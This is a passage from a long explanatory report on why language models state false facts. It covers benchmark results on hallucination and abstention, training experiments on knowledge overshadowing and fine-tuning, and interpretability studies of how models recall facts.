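These three models give false answers to between a few per cent and more than a fifth of hard closed-book questions. Most of the difference comes from how readily each one abstains. Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon on this measure of knowledge but still gives over four times as many false answers.

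### Knowing more and abstaining more

A model can raise its net score by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The March 2026 results cover several pairs of successive models from the same company, and these two ways of improving look very different. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis gave for each model.

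| Older and newer model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 56% to 55% | 40% to 22% | 91% to 50% | 16 to 33 |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 (Z AI) | 29% to 27% | 64% to 25% | 90% to 34% | −35 to 2 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 44% to 52% | 45% to 42% | 80% to 87% | −1 to 10 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro doubled its predecessor's net score without getting any more questions right. GLM-5 got slightly fewer right than GLM-4.7 but gave false answers to 39 fewer questions per hundred. GPT-5.3 Codex got more right than GPT-5.2, but it gave false answers to an even larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

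Abstaining helps readers who would otherwise have believed a false answer, but it doesn't change the facts the model has stored. The benefit also depends on whether the model abstains in ordinary use, without an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

A single release reveals little about the trend, as OpenAI's models show. In 2025 the company reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before answering, made more false claims than the older o1 on PersonQA, an in-house test of questions about people. On AA-Omniscience, o3 and o4-mini also gave more wrong answers than o1. While o1 got 35% right and 45% wrong, o3 got 38% right and 54% wrong, and the smaller o4-mini got 25% right and 60% wrong.

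Later OpenAI models did better, though not steadily. The share of wrong answers fell to 49% with GPT-5 and 32% with GPT-5.1, rose to 45% with GPT-5.2, and was 37% with GPT-5.5. These figures are for high reasoning settings, and the setting affects the results. At its medium setting, GPT-5.2 got about 38% of questions right and 38% wrong. At its highest setting, it got about 6 more right and 7 more wrong per hundred questions. The extra reasoning seems to have led the model to answer more questions, but only about half of the additional answers were right. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that reasoning models in general are becoming less truthful, since GPT-5.5 gets far more questions right than o1 did and fewer wrong.

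### Larger open models

Companies rarely disclose how large their leading models are, so comparisons by size rely on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family shows this across a wide range of sizes. The table uses the March 2026 figures, with those for the reasoning mode wherever the page listed two modes.

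| Total weights | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 36% | 63% | 37% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 70% | 18% | 80% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 70% | 15% | 82% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 63% | 16% | 80% |
| 122 billion | 25% | 64% | 11% | 85% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 61% | 8% | 89% |

The smallest model gets almost nothing right on this test and usually abstains. As models grow from 4 to 397 billion weights, almost a hundredfold, right answers rise by about 19 points, but wrong answers fall by only about 8. The remaining 10 points of the gain come from abstentions and partly correct answers. The largest model gives the most right answers, but it is also the most likely to state something false when it lacks the right one.

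Other families don't show this pattern. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the rate is 32% at 270 million weights, 99% at 4 billion and 90% at 27 billion. For Meta's Llama 3.1, it is 42% at 8 billion and 75% at 70 billion, but Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the 405-billion version at launch. Differences in how each developer trained its models to respond probably matter more here than size.

The way the hallucination rate is calculated may also explain part of the pattern. The rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. A larger model answers many of the easier questions correctly, so its rate covers a smaller and harder set of questions than a small model's does. The share of all questions answered wrongly avoids this problem, and for Qwen3.5 it does fall with size above 9 billion weights, though slowly and unevenly.

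### Questions about things that don't exist

Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, but people also ask about things that never existed, often without knowing it, because they have misremembered a title or read about something a model made up in an earlier answer. If a user asks what Marie Curie argued in *The Patient Element*, the invented book of essays, the only good reply is that no such book seems to exist.

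For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a test of more than 60,000 invented terms and names. Their software recombines pieces of real names to produce, for example, a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and a disease called "levamisole dermatitis". It then discards any name that occurs in a collection of more than two trillion tokens from web pages, books and academic papers. Their hallucination rate is the share of *all* questions on which the model failed to abstain, so it is not comparable with the rate from AA-Omniscience.

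The wording of the question made a large difference. Jung and Gonen found that models treated an invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists. These are averages over six small open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, and the models varied widely. Across all questions, Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%.

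Jung and Gonen also tested two of Google's larger commercial models, from the now superseded Gemini 2.5 series, on about a thousand invented terms and a similar number of invented names. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.8% of the terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained the meaning of 35% when asked what they meant. For names of events, places and works, the two rates were nearly equal, at 29.3% and 28.6%. The wording of the question therefore has a strong effect in many cases, but not in all. Models in the Qwen 3 family mostly improved with size up to 14 billion weights, but the 32-billion version did worse.

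A model could score well on this test by refusing to answer anything. The three best of the six small models also abstained more often on common, real concepts, so part of their advantage may be general caution. Jung and Gonen also tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect in large numbers. Abstention rates on invented and rare concepts correlated at 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented and common concepts. This supports using the test as a rough guide to long-tail facts, which seldom appear in training data. Invented and rare concepts still aren't equivalent, because a rare concept has a true answer that the model might know.

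Some abstentions also contained false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 23 made specific claims about related, real things, and 11 of those included something false or nonexistent. A model may correctly reply that it can't find *The Patient Element*, and then credit Curie with another book she didn't write. The automatic score would count that reply as a success.

### Right answers with false reasons

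A model can also pass a short-answer test when it has the facts wrong. Suppose the question is whether Marie Curie's doctoral supervisor won a Nobel Prize. The answer is yes, because her supervisor, Gabriel Lippmann, won the 1908 prize in physics. A model that mistakes Becquerel for her supervisor will also answer yes, because Becquerel won a prize too.

*ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to catch such cases automatically. It uses questions generated from databases in which some entries determine others. For example, a film's release year, director and one of its stars together determine its title. One question asks whether Chris Columbus directed a film released in 2001 that starred Emma Watson. The model has to explain its answer, and the software checks that the answer is "yes" and that the explanation includes the title *Harry Potter*.

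The models tended to do worse on explanations than on answers. On yes-or-no questions about books, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 77% of the time, but only 13% of its explanations contained the required keyword. GPT-4 was an exception on films, where it named the right film more often than it gave the right answer. When Oh and colleagues reversed the questions so that the correct answer became "no", Llama 2 went from 5% right to 100% on films because it answered "no" almost every time. All the models in the study are long obsolete, but a bare yes or no is weak evidence of knowledge for any model.

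ERBench looks only for keywords, so it can confirm that the right entity appears but not that the model links it correctly. The explanation "Lippmann, who shared the 1903 prize with her" would pass a search for "Lippmann", even though the link is false. Such cases were uncommon in the study. When Oh and colleagues read 500 responses from each model, the automatic verdict on the explanation was correct for at least 92% of them.

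### What short answers miss in long text

Each question in AA-Omniscience supplies a subject and a relation, as in "Who supervised Marie Curie's doctorate?", and the model fills in the missing entity. If it answers "Becquerel", the test catches the error. But a model that correctly names Becquerel as the person who shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with the Curies might still call him her supervisor in a biography. The test doesn't ask for explanations, so its score doesn't measure that kind of error.

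In longer text, a model can leave out facts it hasn't learned, which may make each claim more likely to be correct than an answer to a hard question. But a biography contains many claims, and any of them can join two real names by the wrong relation. A low hallucination rate on short questions therefore can't be converted into an error rate for a page of prose. Tests of long answers have to check each claim separately, including whether the cited source supports it. In HalluHard, a benchmark of longer conversations, models sometimes cited a real source for details it didn't support, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

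## What training experiments show about the origin of false links

A model's output alone doesn't show whether a false link, such as the claim that Becquerel supervised Curie's doctorate, came from a false source or from a combination of true statements. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training text, so some researchers train models on facts they have chosen, or study models whose training text is public. Models in these experiments stated false links even when their training text contained nothing false.

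### Errors about facts a model has seen

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models only on triples from a large database of facts. They tested each model by giving it a subject and a relation and having it complete the object. They counted an answer as wrong if the training data never joined that object to that subject and relation. The models had no grammar to learn, no false source to copy and no option to abstain.

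Each triple appeared once in each pass through the data. Developers usually train a model for one or a few passes, but Hron and colleagues needed at least 20 to bring a model close to its lowest error rate. Even on their smallest dataset, of about 6.5 million triples, the largest and longest-trained model gave a wrong object for about 5% of the facts it had seen. That model had 1.61 billion weights, roughly ten times as many as a standard formula gives for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation with that much text. A model of the standard size can therefore be expected to misstate some facts that were correct in its training text.

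Always choosing the most probable token reduced the errors from 5% to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the right answers to questions that have several, such as the tracks on an album. A model of the same size trained on ten times as many triples made more errors after the same number of passes, because it had more to store. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts left out of training, and long training eventually raised that error rate.

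Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise a model's false answers, and the detectors scored worse on larger models. The score combines recall (the share of errors that a detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Precision depends on how common errors are, although the researchers treat the score as unaffected by this. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of 94%. If only 50 are wrong, it raises 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, and precision falls to 46%. The scores may therefore have fallen at least partly because larger models make fewer errors, rather than because their errors are harder to recognise. In either case, the alarms would be less reliable for users of the larger model.

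### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Some facts appear more often than others in ordinary text. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models are less accurate on facts that appeared rarely in their training data. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models answer questions about popular entities more accurately than questions about obscure ones. These studies linked errors to rarity, but famous and obscure people also differ in many other ways. Rarity alone also doesn't explain which false answer a model gives in place of the true one.

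*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes that false links arise from *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a common fact displaces a rare one that shares part of its wording. The researchers asked OLMo-7B, an open model trained on the public corpus Dolma, for outstanding female AI scientists. The model ignored "female" and included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, in its list. In Dolma, the researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones.

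A few such prompts can't establish a cause, so the researchers taught models invented facts in fixed proportions. Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives an example with six training items, each a question about where an event took place. The answer to five of them is Dubai, including one about a man discovering a passion for jazz. In the sixth, a company called Majorette moves its headquarters from Paris to London, and the answer is Istanbul. The locations are arbitrary, so the model can't work them out from what it already knows. If it answers "Dubai" to the Majorette question, it has combined two statements that were true in its training data into a false one.

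The researchers measure this with a relative hallucination rate, R. It is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability that it gives the common answer where that answer is right. Suppose the model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai questions and 45% of the Istanbul ones (illustrative figures). Then R = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Dividing by the second probability adjusts for how well the model has learned the common answer.

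Zhang and colleagues then related R to three quantities:

- Relative popularity, P, is the number of examples of the common fact divided by the number of examples of the rare one. In the Dubai example, P = 5.
- Relative length, L, is the length of the shared and distinctive wording together, divided by the length of the distinctive wording. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count six shared tokens and one distinctive token, "singer", so L = 7. A model completed this sentence with Kim Jong Un, a politician.
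- Model size, S, is the number of weights.

They trained models on sequences of random tokens, varying one quantity at a time, and fitted a logarithmic formula to each set of results:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The Greek letters set how steeply R rises, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which the fitted line reaches zero. Because the formulas are logarithmic, each doubling of a given variable adds the same amount to R. Going from 5:1 to 10:1 should raise R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1, although the second step adds ten times as many common examples. The formulas can hold only over a limited range, because a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time.

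Zhang and colleagues used these fitted lines to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, and the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average. The figures in their 2024 paper fit the popularity formula less consistently. On location questions, Llama 2 7B had error rates of 51%, 59%, 68% and 74% at ratios of 10, 25, 50 and 100 to 1, an average rise of about 7 points per doubling and close to a straight line. But the error rate of GPT-J, an older open model, went from 29% to 40%, 52% and 76%, and the last doubling added about twice as much as the one before.

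The proposed cause is over-generalisation, in which the model extends a common pattern to cases where it doesn't apply. To support this, the researchers derive a limit on the model's error for the common facts:

error on new cases ≲ error in training + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of common examples, "complexity" measures how easily the model could fit random noise, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The factor μ shrinks as the shared wording gets relatively longer. Raising m or making the shared wording relatively longer lowers the limit, so the model should apply the common pattern more reliably. This prediction matches the direction of the experiments, but the limit covers only the common facts and doesn't give the probability that their pattern spreads to rare ones. In a more direct test in the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues strengthened weight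 decay, a standard setting that discourages large weights and usually helps a model generalise, and overshadowing increased.

A further test suggests that the model often still has the rare answer. The 2025 paper's method, CoDA, hides words in the prompt one at a time to find those that have little effect on the model's output. It then favours answers that become more probable when those words are present. On questions about the time of an event, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 41% to 65% without further training. If the model had lost the rare facts entirely, changing how it selects words could hardly have recovered them.

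Overshadowing is also a plausible explanation of the Becquerel error. "Who supervised Marie Curie's doctorate?" and "Who shared Marie Curie's Nobel Prize?" share most of their subject matter, and there is probably much more text about the prize. A model that gives too little weight to "supervised" would answer "Becquerel", even if every page it had learned from was accurate. Nobody has trained a model to test this case.

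### Whether larger models overshadow more

Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. They suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently, so that rare facts merge into common patterns. The table shows the relative hallucination rate, in per cent, from the 2024 experiments on random tokens.

| Model | Weights | At 10:1 | At 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
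|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

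Model size has only a weak effect within the Pythia family, whose members differ mainly in size. The average rises by less than 5 points from the smallest model to the largest, and at 100:1 the smallest has a higher rate than the largest. Phi-2 has the same number of weights as the largest Pythia model, yet its average is almost 7 points higher. Much of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from other differences between families.

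The later paper extends the range to 13 billion weights and reports a clearer trend, but its training sets were very small. The synthetic set had at most about 20 million tokens (the paper's text and a table differ by a factor of ten), so the largest model had more than 600 weights per token. Ordinary pre-training uses far more tokens than weights. OLMo-7B, for example, has 7 billion weights and a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 tokens per weight. The size effect may therefore not hold in ordinary pre-training.

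The finding also seems to conflict with Hron and colleagues' result that larger models made fewer errors on facts they had seen, but the two experiments measured different things. Hron and colleagues presented every triple equally often and counted all errors, whereas Zhang and colleagues set a rare fact against a common one and counted only errors in which the common fact replaced the rare one. A larger model could learn many more rare facts overall and still be more likely, when it misses one, to replace it with a related common fact. AA-Omniscience can't show whether this happens, because it doesn't identify which wrong answers came from overshadowing.

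Zhang and colleagues offer only individual examples for large commercial models. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper comparing scaling laws across model designs, it named Kaplan, whose own paper on scaling laws is much better known, instead of Yi Tay. Overshadowing predicts this kind of error, but one answer can't show that such errors are more common in larger models.

### How a few words can trigger a false answer

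In the overshadowing experiments, the researchers chose in advance which facts would compete. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, instead started from false answers and searched for the words in the prompt that had produced them. They looked for a *subsequence*, which is some of the prompt's tokens in their original order but not necessarily adjacent.

In one example, OLMo-7B had to continue a passage about a successful singer born in New York that ended with "He is El". The model completed the name as Elton John, who is English, although Elvis Crespo would have fitted. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John even more likely. Elton John composed songs for that film, and the link between the two names affected the prediction even though the sentence was negative and had nothing to do with the singer's birthplace.

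Sun and colleagues define the association between a piece of output, o, and a subsequence of the input, s, as

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output, given s in the input) / P(o in the output) ]

If "Elton John" appears in 1% of a model's outputs overall but in 20% when the prompt contains "Lion" and "King", the ratio is 20 and Ψ is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). Ψ would be zero if the words made no difference. If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up, and a false name is more likely than the true one when its total is higher (assuming both names are equally common overall). Sun and colleagues offer this as an intuitive account rather than a proof, and words in real sentences are seldom independent.

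They can't calculate Ψ over every possible prompt, so they estimate it. Their program makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, for example "Raymond" with "Robert". It scores each token by how strongly its presence predicts the false output, then keeps the best 20 candidates and extends each by one token. It repeats this process until the subsequence reaches its maximum length or the score stops improving.

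To check the result, the researchers placed the subsequence in new prompts, filled the remaining positions with random tokens or text from other models, and counted how often the same false output returned. When they kept half of the original tokens, the false output returned 46.5% of the time for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 42.5% for OLMo-7B. The best of the older methods for finding influential words reached 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively.

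In one trace, OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to summarise a research paper from its web address alone. It instead described a very famous paper from the same year, on the Adam training method. Fragments of the address, including part of the number that identifies the paper, triggered the error. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when these fragments appeared in a prompt that was otherwise meaningless or about a cat jumping over the moon.

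Sun and colleagues then searched OLMo's training corpus. For each trigger, they calculated the share of documents containing it that also contained the false output. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error in the model. A document can contain both pieces of text without stating anything false, as an article about the Lion King's music would, so a model can learn a false association from accurate documents. But the search counted documents regardless of what they stated, so the correlation can't rule out that a particular error came from a document that stated it.

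Co-occurrence could also explain the false accusation against the court reporter Martin Bernklau, if the model linked his name to the crimes but did not retain that he had reported on them. Researchers could test that explanation with Sun and colleagues' method only on a model they can prompt repeatedly, and they would need that model's training text to trace the association further.

### The order in which models learn facts

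Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model throughout its training. They invented people, each with a name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer, and generated short biographies of them in varied wording. No attribute could be worked out from another, and the test used sentence forms the model hadn't seen for that person, so to answer correctly the model had to have learned the fact, not just memorised a sentence. The standard model had 44 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary.

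The model learned in three phases. First, it learned how common each attribute was in the population, but nothing about individuals. If 2% of the people came from Shanghai, it would give everyone about a 2% probability of coming from Shanghai. Its performance then stopped improving for a time almost proportional to the number of people. During this plateau, the network formed the parts that later retrieve facts. Finally, the model began to connect each person with their own attributes.

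In this last phase, the model first recalled correct facts, and it also began to make confident errors about people absent from training. Given one of their names, it no longer spread its probabilities according to how common each value was in the population, but strongly favoured particular values, usually wrong ones. The resulting false statements resemble entity errors. Birthplaces sampled at random in the first phase would also have been mostly false, but the probabilities would have reflected the model's lack of information about the person. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned, so some sign of unfamiliarity remained.

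Zucchet and colleagues also varied how often each person appeared. When some people were much more common than others, the plateau became shorter, because the model learned from the common cases how to retrieve facts in general. After the plateau, the imbalance slowed learning because the remaining people rarely appeared, so a model that stops training early will have learned less about them. Training first on a small group and then on everyone equally gave better results than keeping the frequencies equal or unequal throughout.

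### New facts after pre-training

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it never learned in pre-training leads to errors about other things. The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that is now outdated, and questions made from Wikidata triples, such as "Where is Paris located?"

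Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model each question 170 times. They used ten sets of examples in the prompt, and for each set they collected 16 random samples and one greedy answer, which is built by choosing the most probable token at each step. They classed a fact as highly known if the greedy answer was always right, maybe known if it was right for only some sets, and weakly known if only random samples were ever right. The model never answered 36% of the questions correctly, and they classed those facts as unknown.

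They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on equal numbers of facts from each class. The table shows the percentage of test questions each copy answered correctly at the best stopping point and after 50 passes through the training set, when the model had learned all of it.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
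|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The last row shows the greatest damage. After thorough training on facts that were new to it, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had previously got right every time, none of which were in the fine-tuning data. Training on facts the model had got right only some of the time gave the best overall results, better than training on facts it had got right every time.

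The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, it had learned most of the known facts in a mixed training set but few of the unknown ones, which had done little harm by then. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern across mixtures with a linear equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. On questions about relations absent from the fine-tuning data, the harm was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. For example, learning where places are located could make the model worse at naming company founders.

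Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learned a habit of answering without stored knowledge to support the answer. Zucchet and colleagues' results suggest another cause, that new facts overwrite old ones. When they fine-tuned their model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. They reproduced the main pattern in a very simple network that only stored associations and had nothing like a habit of answering. Mixing some of the original biographies into the new data reduced the loss of knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

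In another test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half of the training facts unknown, the ordinary model had answered every test question and got 43% right at its best point. The retrained model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every hundred questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before. The retrained model's accuracy on the questions it answered also stayed the same through 50 passes over the training data. The new labels removed both the unknown facts and the practice in guessing, so the test can't show whether the errors come from a bad habit or from overwriting.

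### From small models to current ones

Researchers who control the training text can change a single condition, such as the number of times a fact appears, and attribute the change in errors to it. They can also exclude a false source or a poor search result as the cause. For the leading commercial models, researchers can't make even the first measurement in Zhang and colleagues' formula, because the training text is unpublished. To find P for Curie's supervisor and her fellow prize-winner, they would have to count every sentence in that text that expresses either fact, in any wording or language.

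Hron and colleagues' triples each had only one wording, whereas ordinary text may state Curie's birthplace thousands of times and repeat it in accounts of her childhood. This repetition probably makes common facts easier to learn than these experiments suggest. But it also makes some facts more frequent than others, and a common fact can then displace a rare one.

Most of the experimental models also had to give an answer, whereas current models can abstain. Developers may already have acted on some of these results. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta kept Llama 3's fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pre-training. The harm they measured in PaLM 2-S may therefore be smaller in models trained this way.

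In most of the tests, the model supplies one missing item at the end of a question or sentence, so these tests, like AA-Omniscience, can't measure how often false links appear in longer text.

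## How a model recalls a fact internally, and why it answers when it cannot

Training experiments link false answers to the text a model learned from, but they don't show how the network produces them. To study that, researchers read the numbers a network computes on the way to its next token, then change some of them and see whether the output changes. Their results suggest that one process retrieves a fact about an entity and a separate one determines whether the model begins an answer or a refusal. When retrieval fails and the model begins an answer anyway, the answer is usually false.

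### How a stored fact reaches the output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token in the prompt, a transformer computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds something to it. For token i at layer ℓ:

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

The term a comes from *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Each attention layer has several "heads" that work in parallel. The term m comes from a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. Information about the subject of a question therefore has to reach that position, and only attention can carry it there.

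*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used this fact to trace recall in two older open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". The researchers blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers.

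From this and further tests, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps:

1. The early layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many things associated with the subject.
2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last position in the sentence.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's enriched vector.

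To see what the enriched vector contains, the researchers converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. For "Iron Man", the top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Almost half of a typical subject's top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

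The enriched vector can also contain false associations. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The conversion to words is approximate, so this list isn't an exact record of what the model has stored.

In 68.2% of GPT-2's answers, the eventual answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's update to the last position during extraction. In the subject's own vector, the same token ranked about 1,000th on average. The attention heads therefore promote different tokens depending on the relation, rather than simply copying the strongest association.

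If overshadowing explains the Becquerel error, the failure could occur at this step because the relation "supervised" has too little influence to promote Lippmann over Becquerel, who is more strongly associated with Marie Curie in her enriched vector. But Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so this explanation is inferred from how recall succeeds.

### Why a wrong answer is often the right kind of thing

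For some relations, a simple formula can replace most of the steps between the subject's vector and the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested formulas of this form:

R(s) = W × s + b

Here, s is the subject's vector partway through the network, W is a matrix (a table of numbers that rescales and mixes the entries of s), and b is a fixed vector. Each relation has its own W and b. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same formula should convert the vector for Miles Davis into "trumpet" and the vector for Carol Jantsch into "tuba".

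The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation by measuring how small changes to the subject's vector altered the model's output. They then compared the formula with the full model on other subjects, using only facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For almost half of the 47 relations, the formula and the model gave the same first token more than 60% of the time. The formula fitted other relations badly, including the one between a company and its chief executive, so the model must recall those facts in a less regular way.

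Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. They calculated how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the formula to produce "guitar", Cat Stevens's instrument, and put the altered vector into the model. Such edits could change the model's answer, which supports the idea that the model uses something like this formula more strongly than a good fit does.

A map of this kind produces an output for any vector, including one for a name the model has never encountered. A toy example shows why that output tends to be the right type of answer. Suppose each possible answer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for every country, and the second is −1 for France and 1 for Japan. A single number s describes each building, and the map from a building to its country is R(s) = (1, 2s), so the first coordinate of the output is 1 for any s. With s = −0.5 for the Eiffel Tower, the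 output is (1, −1), which is France. With s = 0.5 for Tokyo Tower, it is (1, 1), which is Japan.

An invented building might have s = 0.1. The output is then (1, 0.2), which matches neither country but is closer to Japan. The first coordinate comes from b and doesn't depend on the building, so the answer is a country for any name. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and the type of answer needn't depend on b alone, but the principle is the same.

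In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reasoned that models should therefore give more false answers about unknown subjects when the relation is close to linear. They invented subjects for 15 relations and asked four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights 200 questions about each relation. They instructed the models to reply with a single short phrase. The right response was always a refusal, so any specific answer counted as false.

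They measured linearity on real facts. For each relation, they fitted a map to three quarters of the facts and tested it on the rest:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The vector o represents the true answer, ô is the map's prediction, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for an exact match. A high score means the map brings the subject's vector much closer to the true answer's. Some of the models' false answers illustrate the range of scores.

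| Question about an invented subject | Linearity score of the relation | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems? | 0.62 | Golan Vekstein |
| Which constellation is Bolo-03459 part of? | 0.92 | Scorpius |
| What country is Tedoso Hall in? | 0.94 | United States |

In all four models, false answers were more common for the more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Two larger models from Mistral showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion weights and 0.58 at 123 billion. But the sample is small. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.58 across 15 relations is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.84.

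Linearity also predicted the kind of error that models made about real subjects. When a model gave a wrong answer for a highly linear relation, it more often named something real and of the right type. For example, one model named Nike as the maker of the iISO flash shoe. For less linear relations, the models more often invented names, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. Linear relations therefore seem more prone to entity errors, and less linear ones to fabrication. The models were also more accurate on linear relations when they did answer, so linearity may help them both learn true facts and produce believable false ones.

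A simpler possible explanation is that a model guesses more readily when there are few possible answers, whether or not it uses a linear map. The world has about 200 countries and 88 recognised constellations, but a company's chief executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues tested for this and found that linearity still helped to predict false answers, though they acknowledge they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. They call their finding correlational. To show that the linear map causes false answers, researchers would have to disturb it inside a model and see whether the model gave fewer false answers about invented subjects.

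### Features that respond to familiar names

A model that can produce a plausible answer for any name needs a mechanism for detecting when it should refuse. Researchers have looked for this mechanism with *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Many features correspond to something a person can describe, such as apologies or the names of athletes.

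Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that separate familiar entities from unfamiliar ones in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they calculated a score:

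separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

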